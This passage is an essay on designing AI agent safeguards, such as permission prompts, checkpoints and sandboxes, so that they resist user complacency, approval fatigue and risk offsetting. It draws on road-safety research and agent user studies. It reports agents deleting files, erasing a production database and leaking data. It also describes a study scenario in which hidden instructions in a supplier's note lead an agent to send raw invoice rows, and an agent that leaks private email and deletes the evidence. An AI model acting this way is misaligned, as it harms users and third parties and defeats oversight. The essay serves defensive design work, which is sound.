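# Designing AI agent safeguards that resist user complacency and risk offsetting

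## Why protection can make people less careful

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions on a user's behalf, over several steps. For example, an agent can log in to a shop's payment account, issue a refund and email the customer, whereas a chatbot would explain how to issue the refund. Software developers already use agents heavily, through products such as Claude Code and Cursor that edit files and run commands by themselves. Agents make mistakes, some of them serious. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes mistakes ranging from deleted files to a production database erased by an agent from the company Replit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds unauthorised payments and leaks of private data.

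Vendors build in safeguards that prevent, limit or reverse harm from an agent's actions. A permission prompt asks the user to approve or reject one proposed action before it runs. A sandbox confines the agent to certain files and network addresses, so that a mistake does little damage elsewhere. Checkpoints save the user's files at intervals, and an undo command restores an earlier version. In automated review, a separate model or rule system allows or blocks each action in place of the user.

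All of these safeguards have gaps. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of invoices and email each client the right one, and the agent sends one client somebody else's invoice. Undo will restore the folder but leave the email in the client's inbox.

A careful user can work around a technical gap like that. But a safeguard may also make users less careful, which is a harder problem.

### Complacency, habituation and offsetting

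Three mechanisms can reduce a safeguard's benefit. People often conflate them, but a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

Complacency means checking a system less than its real failure rate warrants, because it usually works. Someone who rarely checks a system that almost never fails is being sensible. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and finds that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Ordinary use of an agent fits this description well, since most people hand over a task so that they can do something else.

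Automation bias, which is closely related to complacency, is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separated the two by examining the first failure after a long run of correct behaviour. Wrong advice at that point triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency because the operator has to notice the problem unaided. An agent can fail its user in either way. It may wrongly describe a folder as obsolete and propose deleting it, or it may delete the folder without mentioning it.

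In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower version of the problem, which she called an "irony of automation". The more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skills and grasp of the situation decay, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same now applies to people who oversee agents. This decay makes complacency harder to treat, because an operator who has lost the skill to judge an action gains little from a reminder to pay attention.

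Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that is repeated without consequence. A user who has approved two hundred harmless commands may no longer read the next one, which is called approval fatigue in the case of permission prompts. The user has become used to the prompts, so they can distrust the agent thoroughly and still click "approve" by reflex. Fewer prompts would help such a user, but a more reliable agent would not, and might make the problem worse because a larger share of the prompts would be harmless.

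Offsetting, or risk compensation, means taking more risk because one feels protected, which cancels part of the safeguard's benefit. In a 2000 lecture surveying the subject, the American road-safety researcher Hedlund described the hypothesis as the idea that people "use up" the additional safety through riskier actions. This can happen even when users are paying attention. For example, someone who learns that an agent keeps checkpoints may let it reorganise a whole archive instead of one folder, while still reading every prompt carefully. The decision may even be a good one. Training users to be vigilant therefore does not address offsetting, and accurately telling them that a safeguard works well could increase it.

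### How far offsetting is established

Most of the evidence comes from cars. In the second half of the 1960s, the United States began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. The economist Sam Peltzman asked whether drivers had responded to the extra protection by driving faster or less carefully. According to a review by the Flemish road-safety centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), he used data from before the rules to project how many people would have died without them, adjusting for alcohol, speed, income and the share of young drivers, and then compared the projection with actual deaths. On balance, regulation seemed to have saved no lives. Harm had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and accidents with property damage had increased. Peltzman was most confident that auto safety regulation "has not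 affected the highway death rate", as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). His companion study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), described the behavioural evidence more cautiously, as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that people offset safety measures almost completely over the long run, whereas Peltzman's theory leaves the size of the offset open. In Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk, compare it with the risk they perceive, and adjust their behaviour until the two match. The theory implies that a country's long-run accident rate depends on how much risk its people will tolerate, and that only measures that change this tolerance do lasting good. His supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and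 injuries fell sharply at once because drivers felt in danger and took great care, but accident rates returned to their earlier level within about a year.

Sweden shows that people respond to the danger they perceive and that this caution wears off, but not that they aim for a fixed level of risk. Wilde gave no independent way to measure that target level, so whenever a safety measure produces a lasting fall in deaths, a defender of the theory can reply that the target must have fallen too. In a rebuttal titled *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rejected Wilde's claim that road-safety research had validated the theory.

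Later evidence also counts against Peltzman's estimate of a complete offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) analysed the years 1947 to 1981 and added factors Peltzman had left out, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. It found some offsetting, but the engineering effects of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and estimated that the federal standards prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. By its estimates, regulated cars also killed somewhat fewer pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory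 predicts that they would kill more.

Pedestrians and cyclists are important in this research because a seat belt can affect them only through the way the driver drives. A count of driver deaths combines two effects, because a belt protects the driver directly but may also make the driver less careful. Some studies of seat belt laws did find harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid reports that Harvey and Durbin's study of the 1983 British law found that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin were cautious about the cause.

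*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) offers an explanation for part of this record. People are more likely to buckle up when the roads are dangerous, so simply correlating belt use with deaths makes belts look less effective than they are. Cohen and Einav had data on actual belt use in every American state from 1983 to 1997, and they isolated the change in use that the laws had caused. They found that higher belt use reduced deaths among car occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among everyone else. They also estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the government's estimate of 5,536. A safeguard can evidently fall well short of its official estimate even when researchers detect no offsetting.

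Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) replicated Cohen and Einav's result in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* and extended the data to 2019. Stricter laws, which let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a seatbelt, were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among occupants, and most of the estimated effects on pedestrian and cyclist deaths were indistinguishable from zero. But in several estimates that weight states by population, deaths outside the car rose when a state moved to the stricter law. Even if those estimates are right, the offset is partial. About 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other road users died each year in the period Cohen and Einav studied, so a 5% fall in occupant deaths would be more than three times as large as a 10% rise in deaths among other road users.

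Studies of individual behavior find larger effects than studies of deaths. An article in the trade magazine ISHN, *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, describes a Dutch experiment in which people who habitually refused seat belts wore one at the experimenter's request. They drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. The article accepts that risk compensation is real but argues that it does not negate the benefit of protection. Evidence from outside driving is mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* cites studies of bicycle helmets with conflicting results. On face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* judged compensation "at best partial", and a later review, *Risk compensation in times of COVID-19* (2024), called the evidence inconclusive.

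Complete offsetting is rare, partial offsetting happens sometimes, and several good studies found no offsetting. None of this research concerns AI agents, but we can still apply what it shows about when offsetting is more likely.

### When people offset

In his lecture, Hedlund argued that people compensate for a safety measure only if it meets all four of the conditions he proposed. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid discusses each condition in turn.

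A safety measure must be visible to make people less careful. Drivers notice new brakes and studded tyres whenever they use them, but not a stronger door frame. This favours safeguards that work in the background, such as a sandbox with no badge to advertise it. People need not think consciously about a visible measure for it to affect them, though. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) fitted an eye tracker to either a helmet or a baseball cap and gave the wearers a laboratory test of risk-taking. The helmet group took more risks, although the helmet could not protect them from anything in the test and the experimenters had presented it only as a mount for the eye tracker. The mixed evidence on helmets is a reason for some doubt, but if the finding is sound, a shield icon might make users less careful even if they never think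 about what it stands for.

To make people less careful, a measure must also change how the task goes or how safe it feels. A one-click undo does both, while a silent log of the agent's actions does neither. Designers can expect users to adapt more to a feature if their working day would feel different without it.

People also need a motive to be less careful. That motive seems stronger with agents than with cars, because saving time is the whole reason to use an agent, and each additional task a user hands over saves more. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated a passed test as a guarantee that the code was correct. Designers cannot remove this motive without defeating the product's purpose, but they can make the risky version of a task a little slower than the safe one.

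Finally, people must be free to change their behaviour. Traffic law controls drivers only loosely, because police enforce most of it only occasionally. Software can be much stricter. If an agent cannot spend more than a set sum, or has no credentials for the production database, then a user's feeling of safety cannot lead to a larger loss. Designers have more control over this condition than over the other three, but restricting the agent also prevents it from doing some tasks.

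The researcher Rune Elvik, among others, expected drivers to adapt more to measures that make accidents less likely, such as antilock brakes, than to measures that make accidents less harmful, such as airbags. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid cites several studies that support this. The usual explanation is that drivers feel good brakes on every trip but get no feedback from an airbag until they crash. This suggests that undo could also make users less careful, because although it limits damage after the event, as an airbag does, they use it all the time.

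### The arithmetic of offsetting

Total harm is the number of risky actions multiplied by the average harm per action. Set both to 1 before the safeguard arrives. If the safeguard cuts harm per action by 60% and nobody changes their behaviour, harm falls to 0.4. Now let users respond by delegating 1.8 times as many risky actions:

0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72

If a safeguard cuts the harm per action by 60% but users take 80% more risky actions, total harm falls by only 28%, so offsetting cancels a little over half of the benefit. In general, a safeguard that removes a share *s* of the harm per action has no net benefit once users multiply their risky actions by 1/(1 − *s*). That means 10 times as many risky actions for a 90% cut, 2.5 times as many for a 60% cut, and about 1.4 times as many for a 30% cut, so weak safeguards are by far the easiest to cancel.

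This calculation assumes that the extra actions are no more harmful than the old ones. If users mainly add tasks they used to think too dangerous, and each of these does twice the usual harm, the total becomes 0.4 × (1 + 0.8 × 2) = 1.04, slightly more than with no safeguard. Complacency and habituation raise the other factor, the harm per action. If users take 80% more actions of the usual kind and also check less, so that the safeguard removes only 40% of the harm per action, the total is 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08. Either change alone would keep the total below 1, the level with no safeguard.

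However, people also gain something when they respond to protection by taking more risk. In a lecture abstract for the transport research centre UTRC, the geographer John Adams writes that drivers with better brakes go faster and brake later, so the potential safety benefit "gets consumed as a performance benefit". The user in the first example above suffers 28% less harm and gets 80% more of these tasks done. Even at the break-even point, the user gets two and a half times as much work done for the same harm, and might reasonably consider that worthwhile.

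Risk offsetting is worse for people who share the harm but not the benefit. In Peltzman's account, the drivers' extra speed harmed pedestrians. With agents, the people harmed could be the client whose invoice went to a stranger, or the colleagues who relied on the database. Offsetting is most concerning when the losses fall on such people, or when users have overestimated their protection.

Six proposals aim to reduce how much protection is lost when users become less careful. Before the user delegates a task, an agent's interface can show which effects undo will not reverse and what risk remains. Designers can remove reassurance cues, such as padlocks and "protected" labels, as browser makers did. They can add more friction, meaning extra time or effort, before actions that could do more harm, so that routine steps stay quick. Users can carry out part of each consequential step themselves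 so that they keep a working knowledge of what the agent is about to do. Designers can also plant harmless test items that look like dangerous requests to check whether a reviewer is still reading. Automated review can take over routine approvals, leaving people with a few decisions that merit their attention.

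## Telling users what cannot be undone and what risk remains

In the invoice example, a user may check nothing if they think undo covers the whole task. If they know that undo cannot recall an email, they can leave the agent alone while it renames and sorts files, then check the recipients before it sends any message.

Plain disclosure, the simplest of the six proposals, means telling users about such limits before they hand over a task or approve an action. It also means telling them the residual risk, which is the harm that could still happen if every safeguard worked as designed.

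A precise list of what can't be undone lets users concentrate on those few steps and relax about the many others. Asking them to be vigilant about everything would take up the time they use agents to save. The list also makes offsetting less harmful by showing users where checkpoints protect them. Delegating more work because checkpoints exist is sensible if the extra work is editing files, but a bad choice if it is changing a live customer database.

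Disclosure is easy to build and doesn't restrict what the agent can do. But it only helps if users see it before they decide and it changes their decision.

### What products tell users, and when

Vendors mostly document the gaps in their checkpoint features. Anthropic publishes one of the fuller lists for Claude Code, whose checkpoints capture edits made with the agent's built-in file-editing tools. They miss changes made by shell commands, which an agent can use to move, delete or overwrite files and run other programs. Rewinding usually does not restore edits by subagents, the helper agents that take on part of a task, and it skips files that are links to other files. These limits all concern files, so users have to work out for themselves that rewinding also cannot undo a sent message or a change to an external database. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, a guide for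 developers who build their own agents, describes the same restriction to edits made with the file tools.

The gaps differ between products, so a user who has learned the limits of one may be wrong about the next. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* lists the same gap for shell commands. Cursor's checkpoints left out the user's manual edits, according to its July 2025 documentation. The command-line version of Amazon's coding agent Kiro ignores files outside the working directory and deletes its checkpoints when the session ends. Docker's *Snapshots* describes a similar restriction to the working directory and excludes new files larger than 2 MiB. Salesforce's Agentforce, however, creates a checkpoint after every tool use, including commands.

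Vendors also encourage users to rely on these features. Kiro's *Checkpoints* describes them as a "safety net" for exploring several approaches "confidently", and Salesforce invites users to "experiment confidently". CodeBuddy tells users they can "always restore to a working state", then explains in the next paragraph that rewinding cannot undo shell changes. That assurance invites users to take more risk, even though rewinding cannot always restore a working state.

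A false promise does more damage at the moment of decision. In August 2025, a user complained on Cursor's forum, in *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history*, that the pop-up for restoring a checkpoint included the words "you can always undo this later", although they could not. This is one complaint about one version of the product, but anyone who believed the pop-up had no reason to make a backup first. Hermes Agent has a better design. It saves a snapshot before each rollback so that users can reverse the rollback, and it lets them preview the changes beforehand, according to Nous Research's *checkpoints and rollback*.

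The table shows when a Claude Code user sees each warning. It combines the checkpoint documentation with Anthropic's guide to permission modes, the settings that determine which actions need the user's approval.

| When the user meets it | What the user learns |
|---|---|
| On opening the documentation | Rewinding does not restore shell changes. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user, "does not guarantee safety". |
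| In the first session that starts in auto mode by default | A notice links to the documentation. |
| In the first session with permission checks switched off | A dialog asks the user to accept responsibility. Later sessions skip it. |
| Before a command that would delete the home folder or another critical location | In most modes a prompt asks for approval. In auto mode on a terminal, the software denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. |
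| On opening the rewind menu | If the agent changed files only through shell commands, the menu has no option to restore them. |
| After restoring files | A message gives the number of linked files that the restore skipped. Their names are in a debug log, if the user turned it on beforehand. |

Users learn the detailed limits of undo either from the documentation, which most people are unlikely to open mid-task, or when they try to restore something they have already lost. The prompt before a deletion appears at the right time but covers only a small set of drastic commands. The statement that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" omits how often the reviewing model misses a dangerous action.

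### What users approve without knowing

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing the files on a user's computer. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. In total, 158 reports describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 point out a weakness without showing any harm from it.

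Failures of user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had allowed actions to run without asking, often by switching on what developers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt did not give users enough information to judge the action. Some reports belong to both groups.

The uninformative prompts showed the command instead of its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it is approving whatever code the script contains. In another example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked for permission to run a dense line of shell script and offered an option never to be asked again about that kind of command. The script only replaced one word in one file, which Codex could have said in plain English.

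Better prompts would not directly help the larger group, who have switched prompts off and will never see them. Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected, because people who face a stream of prompts that nobody can interpret end up allowing everything. That is plausible, but a collection of incident reports cannot establish it.

Among the reports with a known outcome, 40% involved a loss that the user could not fully recover, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder, and several products' checkpoints do not cover anything outside it. These figures probably overstate how often losses are permanent, because people rarely post publicly about files they recovered quickly.

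Developers already try to check high-stakes requests more carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 77% of those 107 said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, and 69% said they are less likely to allow deletions. But only 48% said they read requests carefully, while 34% skim them and 21% approve by default.

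The type of action only roughly indicates how much is at stake. A user can easily restore a deleted file that has a backup, but a harmless-looking command may send an email that nobody can recall. One interviewee preferred to delete files personally, and relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues therefore propose that prompts show whether and how the user can reverse an action, with stronger warnings for irreversible ones. When asked what they wanted, more than half of the practitioners chose a lasting record of the agent's activity, and more than half chose finer control over its access.

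A prompt can describe a command's effects accurately only if the software can predict them, and they are often hard to predict from the command's text. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem with YoloFS, a filesystem that lets the command run but holds its changes in a staging area. The user then sees which files the command altered and decides whether to make the changes permanent. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file such as a login key. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS, and users had fewer interruptions.

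This lets users see what the agent did before the changes become final, which is more reliable than forecasting them. It works only for files, though. An email cannot be undone once the agent sends it, so the user has to know that beforehand.

### Does better information change what people approve?

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, using requests that are hard to judge in isolation. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to fill a file called report.csv with the raw rows from the invoices. It then requests permission to pass this file on to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing where the contents came from.

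The study had 80 participants, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each person judged six harmless and six dangerous requests, for 960 decisions in all. The conventional prompt briefly described the action. A second version added exact details, such as the file and recipient. A third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a statement of the consequence, such as that the agent built this attachment from raw invoice rows and sending it would pass them to the auditor.

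| Interface | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

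Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The ledger and the log contained identical facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organising the information. After statistical adjustment, the ledger reduced dangerous approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Because the interval includes zero, the study does not establish that organisation alone makes people safer. Decisions were about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log.

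Even with the best interface, participants still approved almost a quarter of the dangerous requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the ledger did no better than the log, and participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

The ledger also took twice as long to read as the conventional prompt, and participants rated the work as considerably more demanding. The extra reading time needed to prevent one dangerous approval depends heavily on how rare dangerous requests are. In the experiment, half the requests were dangerous on average, far more than in ordinary use. If a user saw 1,000 prompts and one was dangerous, replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger would, at the study's rates, add about 4.7 hours of reading and lower the chance of approving the dangerous request from 55% to 24%. That is roughly 15 hours for each dangerous approval prevented,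 and the user would also turn down nearly 60 more harmless requests. If one prompt in 20 were dangerous, preventing an approval would take about 18 minutes.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that people would stay as alert when almost every prompt is harmless. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Showing a detailed disclosure on every prompt would mostly waste the user's time, so designers should reserve it for actions that are likely to matter.

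Users of the ledger must also trust the software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test without human participants, this software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent. To address this, they link every claim to its evidence and show where evidence is missing. They have not yet tested whether people would catch a false summary.

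They also used the same software to block actions automatically. For one agent, this cut the test runs that caused unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the harmless tasks it completed fell only from 104 to 100. When software can recognise a violation this well, blocking it is much better than asking a person to read about it. Disclosure is more useful for cases that software cannot decide.

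### When people skip the warning, or find it reassuring

The participants in the ledger study only had to judge requests. People busy with their own work pay less attention and may miss a warning even the first time it appears, before habituation sets in.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people three tasks each, such as choosing a job candidate, answering emails or planning a trip. In every task, the researchers had compromised the agent so that it worked against the user. Participants saw one of three warnings: a disclaimer at the start, a small reminder beside each of the agent's replies, or an alert that interrupted the task when the agent produced something suspicious. Participants had to acknowledge the alert before they could continue.

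Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing a risk. By that measure, 8.6% of users noticed a risk with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Only 24% of users had noticed the disclaimer itself. Several of Claude Code's warnings appear only once, at first run, which looks like the weakest option.

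The advantage of the alert over the reminder is less certain. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people, but their results tables list 183, 60 and 60. With groups of 60, the difference between the reminder and the alert would be three people. The alert also had an unrealistic advantage because every task contained an attack, so the experiment cannot show how often users would reject good work after a false alarm.

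Interrupting users with an alert helped most where they could easily check the agent's output. In the cover-letter task, the share of users who noticed a risk rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert, and in the web-search task it rose from 9.8% to 50%. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task, where the agent had inflated a competitor's price, and from 9.3% to 15% in the email task, where the agent sent out private information and then deleted the evidence. So the alert helped least with the kind of action that no checkpoint can reverse, probably because users had no quick way to see what was wrong.

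The same study supports a more worrying objection, that warnings can reassure people. Users who missed the attack often reported more trust in the agent afterwards, particularly if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". They seem to have taken the warning as a sign that somebody was looking out for them. The reminder and the alert made more people notice a risk, but many of the others came away more trusting. The study had no group that saw no warning at all, so we cannot tell how much of the added trust came from the warnings and how much came from the agent appearing to work well.

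If this effect is real, the wording of an undo disclosure matters a lot. "Undo does not cover sent emails" could lead users to think undo covers everything else. A "protected by undo" label would be worse, for the same reason browser makers removed the padlock. It seems safer to state the limit that applies to the current action and make no general claim about protection.

Disclosure can also affect the party that discloses. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Advisers whose conflict of interest was disclosed to the estimators exaggerated more than those whose conflict stayed hidden, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The advisers may have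 felt freer to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned.

The experiment involved advisers and a jar of coins, so it provides little direct evidence about agent vendors. But a company that has asked its users to accept responsibility in a dialog may similarly feel freer to ship a risky feature. It would be sensible for vendors not to count disclosure as a safeguard until they have measured its effect on what users do.

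Research on medicines is more encouraging. *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch, 2009) reports two randomised trials of a one-page table that shows how people fared with and without a drug. Readers of the table understood the benefits and side effects far better than readers of the small print that usually accompanied drug advertisements, and they were much more likely to choose the better of two heartburn drugs. People can evidently use information about risk if it is short, concrete and in a standard layout. But the participants had agreed to read about drugs and answer questions, so the trials don't show whether an agent user with a deadline would look at such a table.

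### A rewritten prompt

In the invoice example, a conventional prompt might look like this:

> Allow this command?
> `python3 send_invoices.py --month march`
>
> Yes / Yes, and don't ask again / No

Here is a version that names the effect, the undo limit and the residual risk:

> **Email 14 clients one invoice each?**
>
> You cannot recall these emails. Undo restores only the invoice folder.
>
> Two file names do not match the client:
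> Harlow Ltd would get `0311_Hadley.pdf`
> Hadley & Co would get `0312_Harlow.pdf`
>
> This check compares names only. It will not catch an invoice saved under the wrong name.
>
> Open the two files / Send the other 12 / Cancel

The software should take the number of emails, the recipients and the attachments from the outgoing messages, because the agent's description could be wrong. If it cannot determine them, it should show that in the prompt ("This script may send emails. The number and recipients are unknown"). The user can check the two mismatched names in a few seconds, and interruptions worked best for such quick checks in the study by Li and colleagues. The prompt has no option to stop asking, because approval of this batch is not evidence about the next one.

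Reading this prompt might take half a minute, judging by the ledger study. That is reasonable before the agent sends 14 irreversible emails but far too long before it renames each file, so it should rename files without a prompt. None of the experiments above tested an undo limit on its own. A good test would add that one line to the prompts of people doing their own work, where dangerous requests are rare, then measure how many of the dangerous ones they stop and whether they start delegating riskier tasks.

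## Removing signs of safety, as browsers did with the padlock

Besides disclosing dangers, designers can remove reassurance cues such as padlocks, shields and green ticks. The case for removing them is that they usually certify one narrow property, while users read them as a general promise. A shield beside an agent's name might mean only that the agent runs in a sandbox. A user who takes it to mean that the agent is safe may let it email invoices to clients without checking them, although the sandbox does not prevent it from sending an invoice to the wrong client.

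The best evidence on this idea comes from web browsers. They showed a padlock for more than two decades, researchers repeatedly studied how people used it, and Google eventually removed it from Chrome.

### What the padlock and the badge certified

Browsers showed a padlock when they loaded a page over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, HTTP. HTTPS stops other people on the network, such as whoever runs a café's wifi, from reading or altering the traffic. The browser also checks the site's certificate, which the owner usually gets by proving control of the domain name.

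A padlock doesn't show that a site's owner is honest. A thief can register "bankofthevvest", with two v's in place of the w, get a valid certificate for that name and copy the real bank's login page. A customer who logs in there sends their password to the thief over an encrypted connection, with a padlock on the screen.

Extended-validation certificates were meant to close this gap. A site's owner paid more and waited days or weeks while the issuer checked that a real legal entity ran the site. Browsers then displayed the entity's name beside the address or turned the address bar green. But Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, describe how one researcher registered a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different American state from the well-known payments firm and obtained a genuine certificate in that name. Another got one for a company called "Identity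 Verified". The legal name of a legitimate site's owner could also confuse people, as with the personal finance site Mint, whose badge read "Intuit Inc."

Most phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, came to use ordinary certificates, so by early 2021 the padlock was almost useless for telling a real bank from a fake one. PhishLabs' *More than half of phishing sites use HTTPS* put the share at 58% in the first quarter of 2019, up from 46% a quarter earlier, partly because attackers could create basic certificates for free. *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022) cites a later PhishLabs figure of 82.7% for the first quarter of 2021.

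### What people noticed and what they understood

A padlock can alert people to an unencrypted page only if they notice that it is missing. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested whether they do, with 67 customers of one bank, most of them students. Some logged in to their own accounts, and others played a customer using a test account. After one normal login, the researchers removed the padlock and the letters "https" from the browser. They could verify the responses of 63 people, all of whom still entered the password.

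The researchers then removed a picture that each customer had chosen in advance, which the bank displayed to prove that its login page was real. The bank repeatedly told customers not to log in without it, but 58 of 60 logged in anyway, including 23 of the 25 using their own accounts. Many people stopped only when a full-page warning replaced the login page, and 30 of 57 still carried on. One participant explained that he had ignored the warning because he saw his picture in its usual place.

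Everyone saw these changes in the same order, so the study cannot show exactly how much better a warning works than a missing sign. The bank's emphasis on the picture may also have drawn attention away from the padlock. Still, the padlock was giving these customers very little protection, since nobody stopped when it was missing.

The extended-validation badge, a green address bar, did no better. Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, asked 27 people to judge whether each of 12 pages was real or fraudulent. One group saw green bars on the real sites, another saw them after reading the browser's help file, and a control group saw none. The green bar did not help people spot misspelled addresses or fake browser windows drawn inside a page. Nobody who saw it without reading the help file reported using the colour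 to decide. With about nine people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. But the participants knew they were looking for fakes, which should have made the badge more useful than in ordinary browsing.

People who noticed the padlock often misread it, though the measured rate depends on how researchers asked. *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (Felt, Reeder and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 1,329 Chrome users, who answered in their own words while browsing. Almost everyone asked about the green padlock connected it with security, and 40% described some feature of the connection. Only about 3% wrote that it meant the site was trustworthy. The white page icon that Chrome then used for unencrypted pages was much less clear. Only 21% of those asked about it said the page was not secure, and 9% took it for the website's own logo or a placeholder for one. The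 respondents were 90% male and came largely from technology websites, so Chrome users in general probably understood the icons less well.

When von Zezschwitz and colleagues gave 1,880 American Chrome users a list of possible meanings for the padlock, only 11% ticked the secure connection and nothing else. Another 59% ticked it along with other meanings, and 30% ticked only other meanings. The researchers classed the last two groups, 89% in total, as having misconceptions. That seems too strict for people who only ticked "the website is secure", which is loose wording more than a dangerous belief. But 51% thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site, and that belief could lead to their password being stolen. Carroll, in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?*, reported in 2023 that just 5% of UK adults understood the padlock.

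### How browsers took the signs away

Google planned the change as a gradual reversal. In 2018 it announced that it would remove Chrome's positive signs "so that the default unmarked state is secure". The main steps were:

| Date | Change in Chrome |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Unencrypted pages that ask for passwords or card numbers carry the label "Not secure". |
| July 2018 | All unencrypted pages carry the label. |
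| September 2018 | Encrypted pages lose the word "Secure" and keep the padlock. |
| September 2019 | Chrome 77 moves the extended-validation name out of the address bar, into a panel that opens with a click. |
| September 2023 | Chrome 117 replaces the padlock with a neutral "tune" icon, a pair of sliders, which opens the same panel. |

Other browser makers made similar choices about the badge. Apple had already dropped the company name from Safari in 2018, although it kept the site's domain in green, and Brave chose not to display the badge. Firefox moved the name into a panel in October 2019. By contrast, when Felt and colleagues tested UC Browser in 2016, its iPhone version displayed a green shield on every page, encrypted or not.

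Meanwhile, the warnings grew stronger. In October 2025, Google announced that it planned to make Chrome ask users for permission by default before it first opened any unencrypted public site, starting with Chrome 154, due in October 2026.

### Did removing the signs make anyone more careful?

People may ignore a sign of safety or trust it too much, and both are reasons to remove it. But only those who trust it too much can become more careful when it is removed, because people who never looked at the padlock will behave as before.

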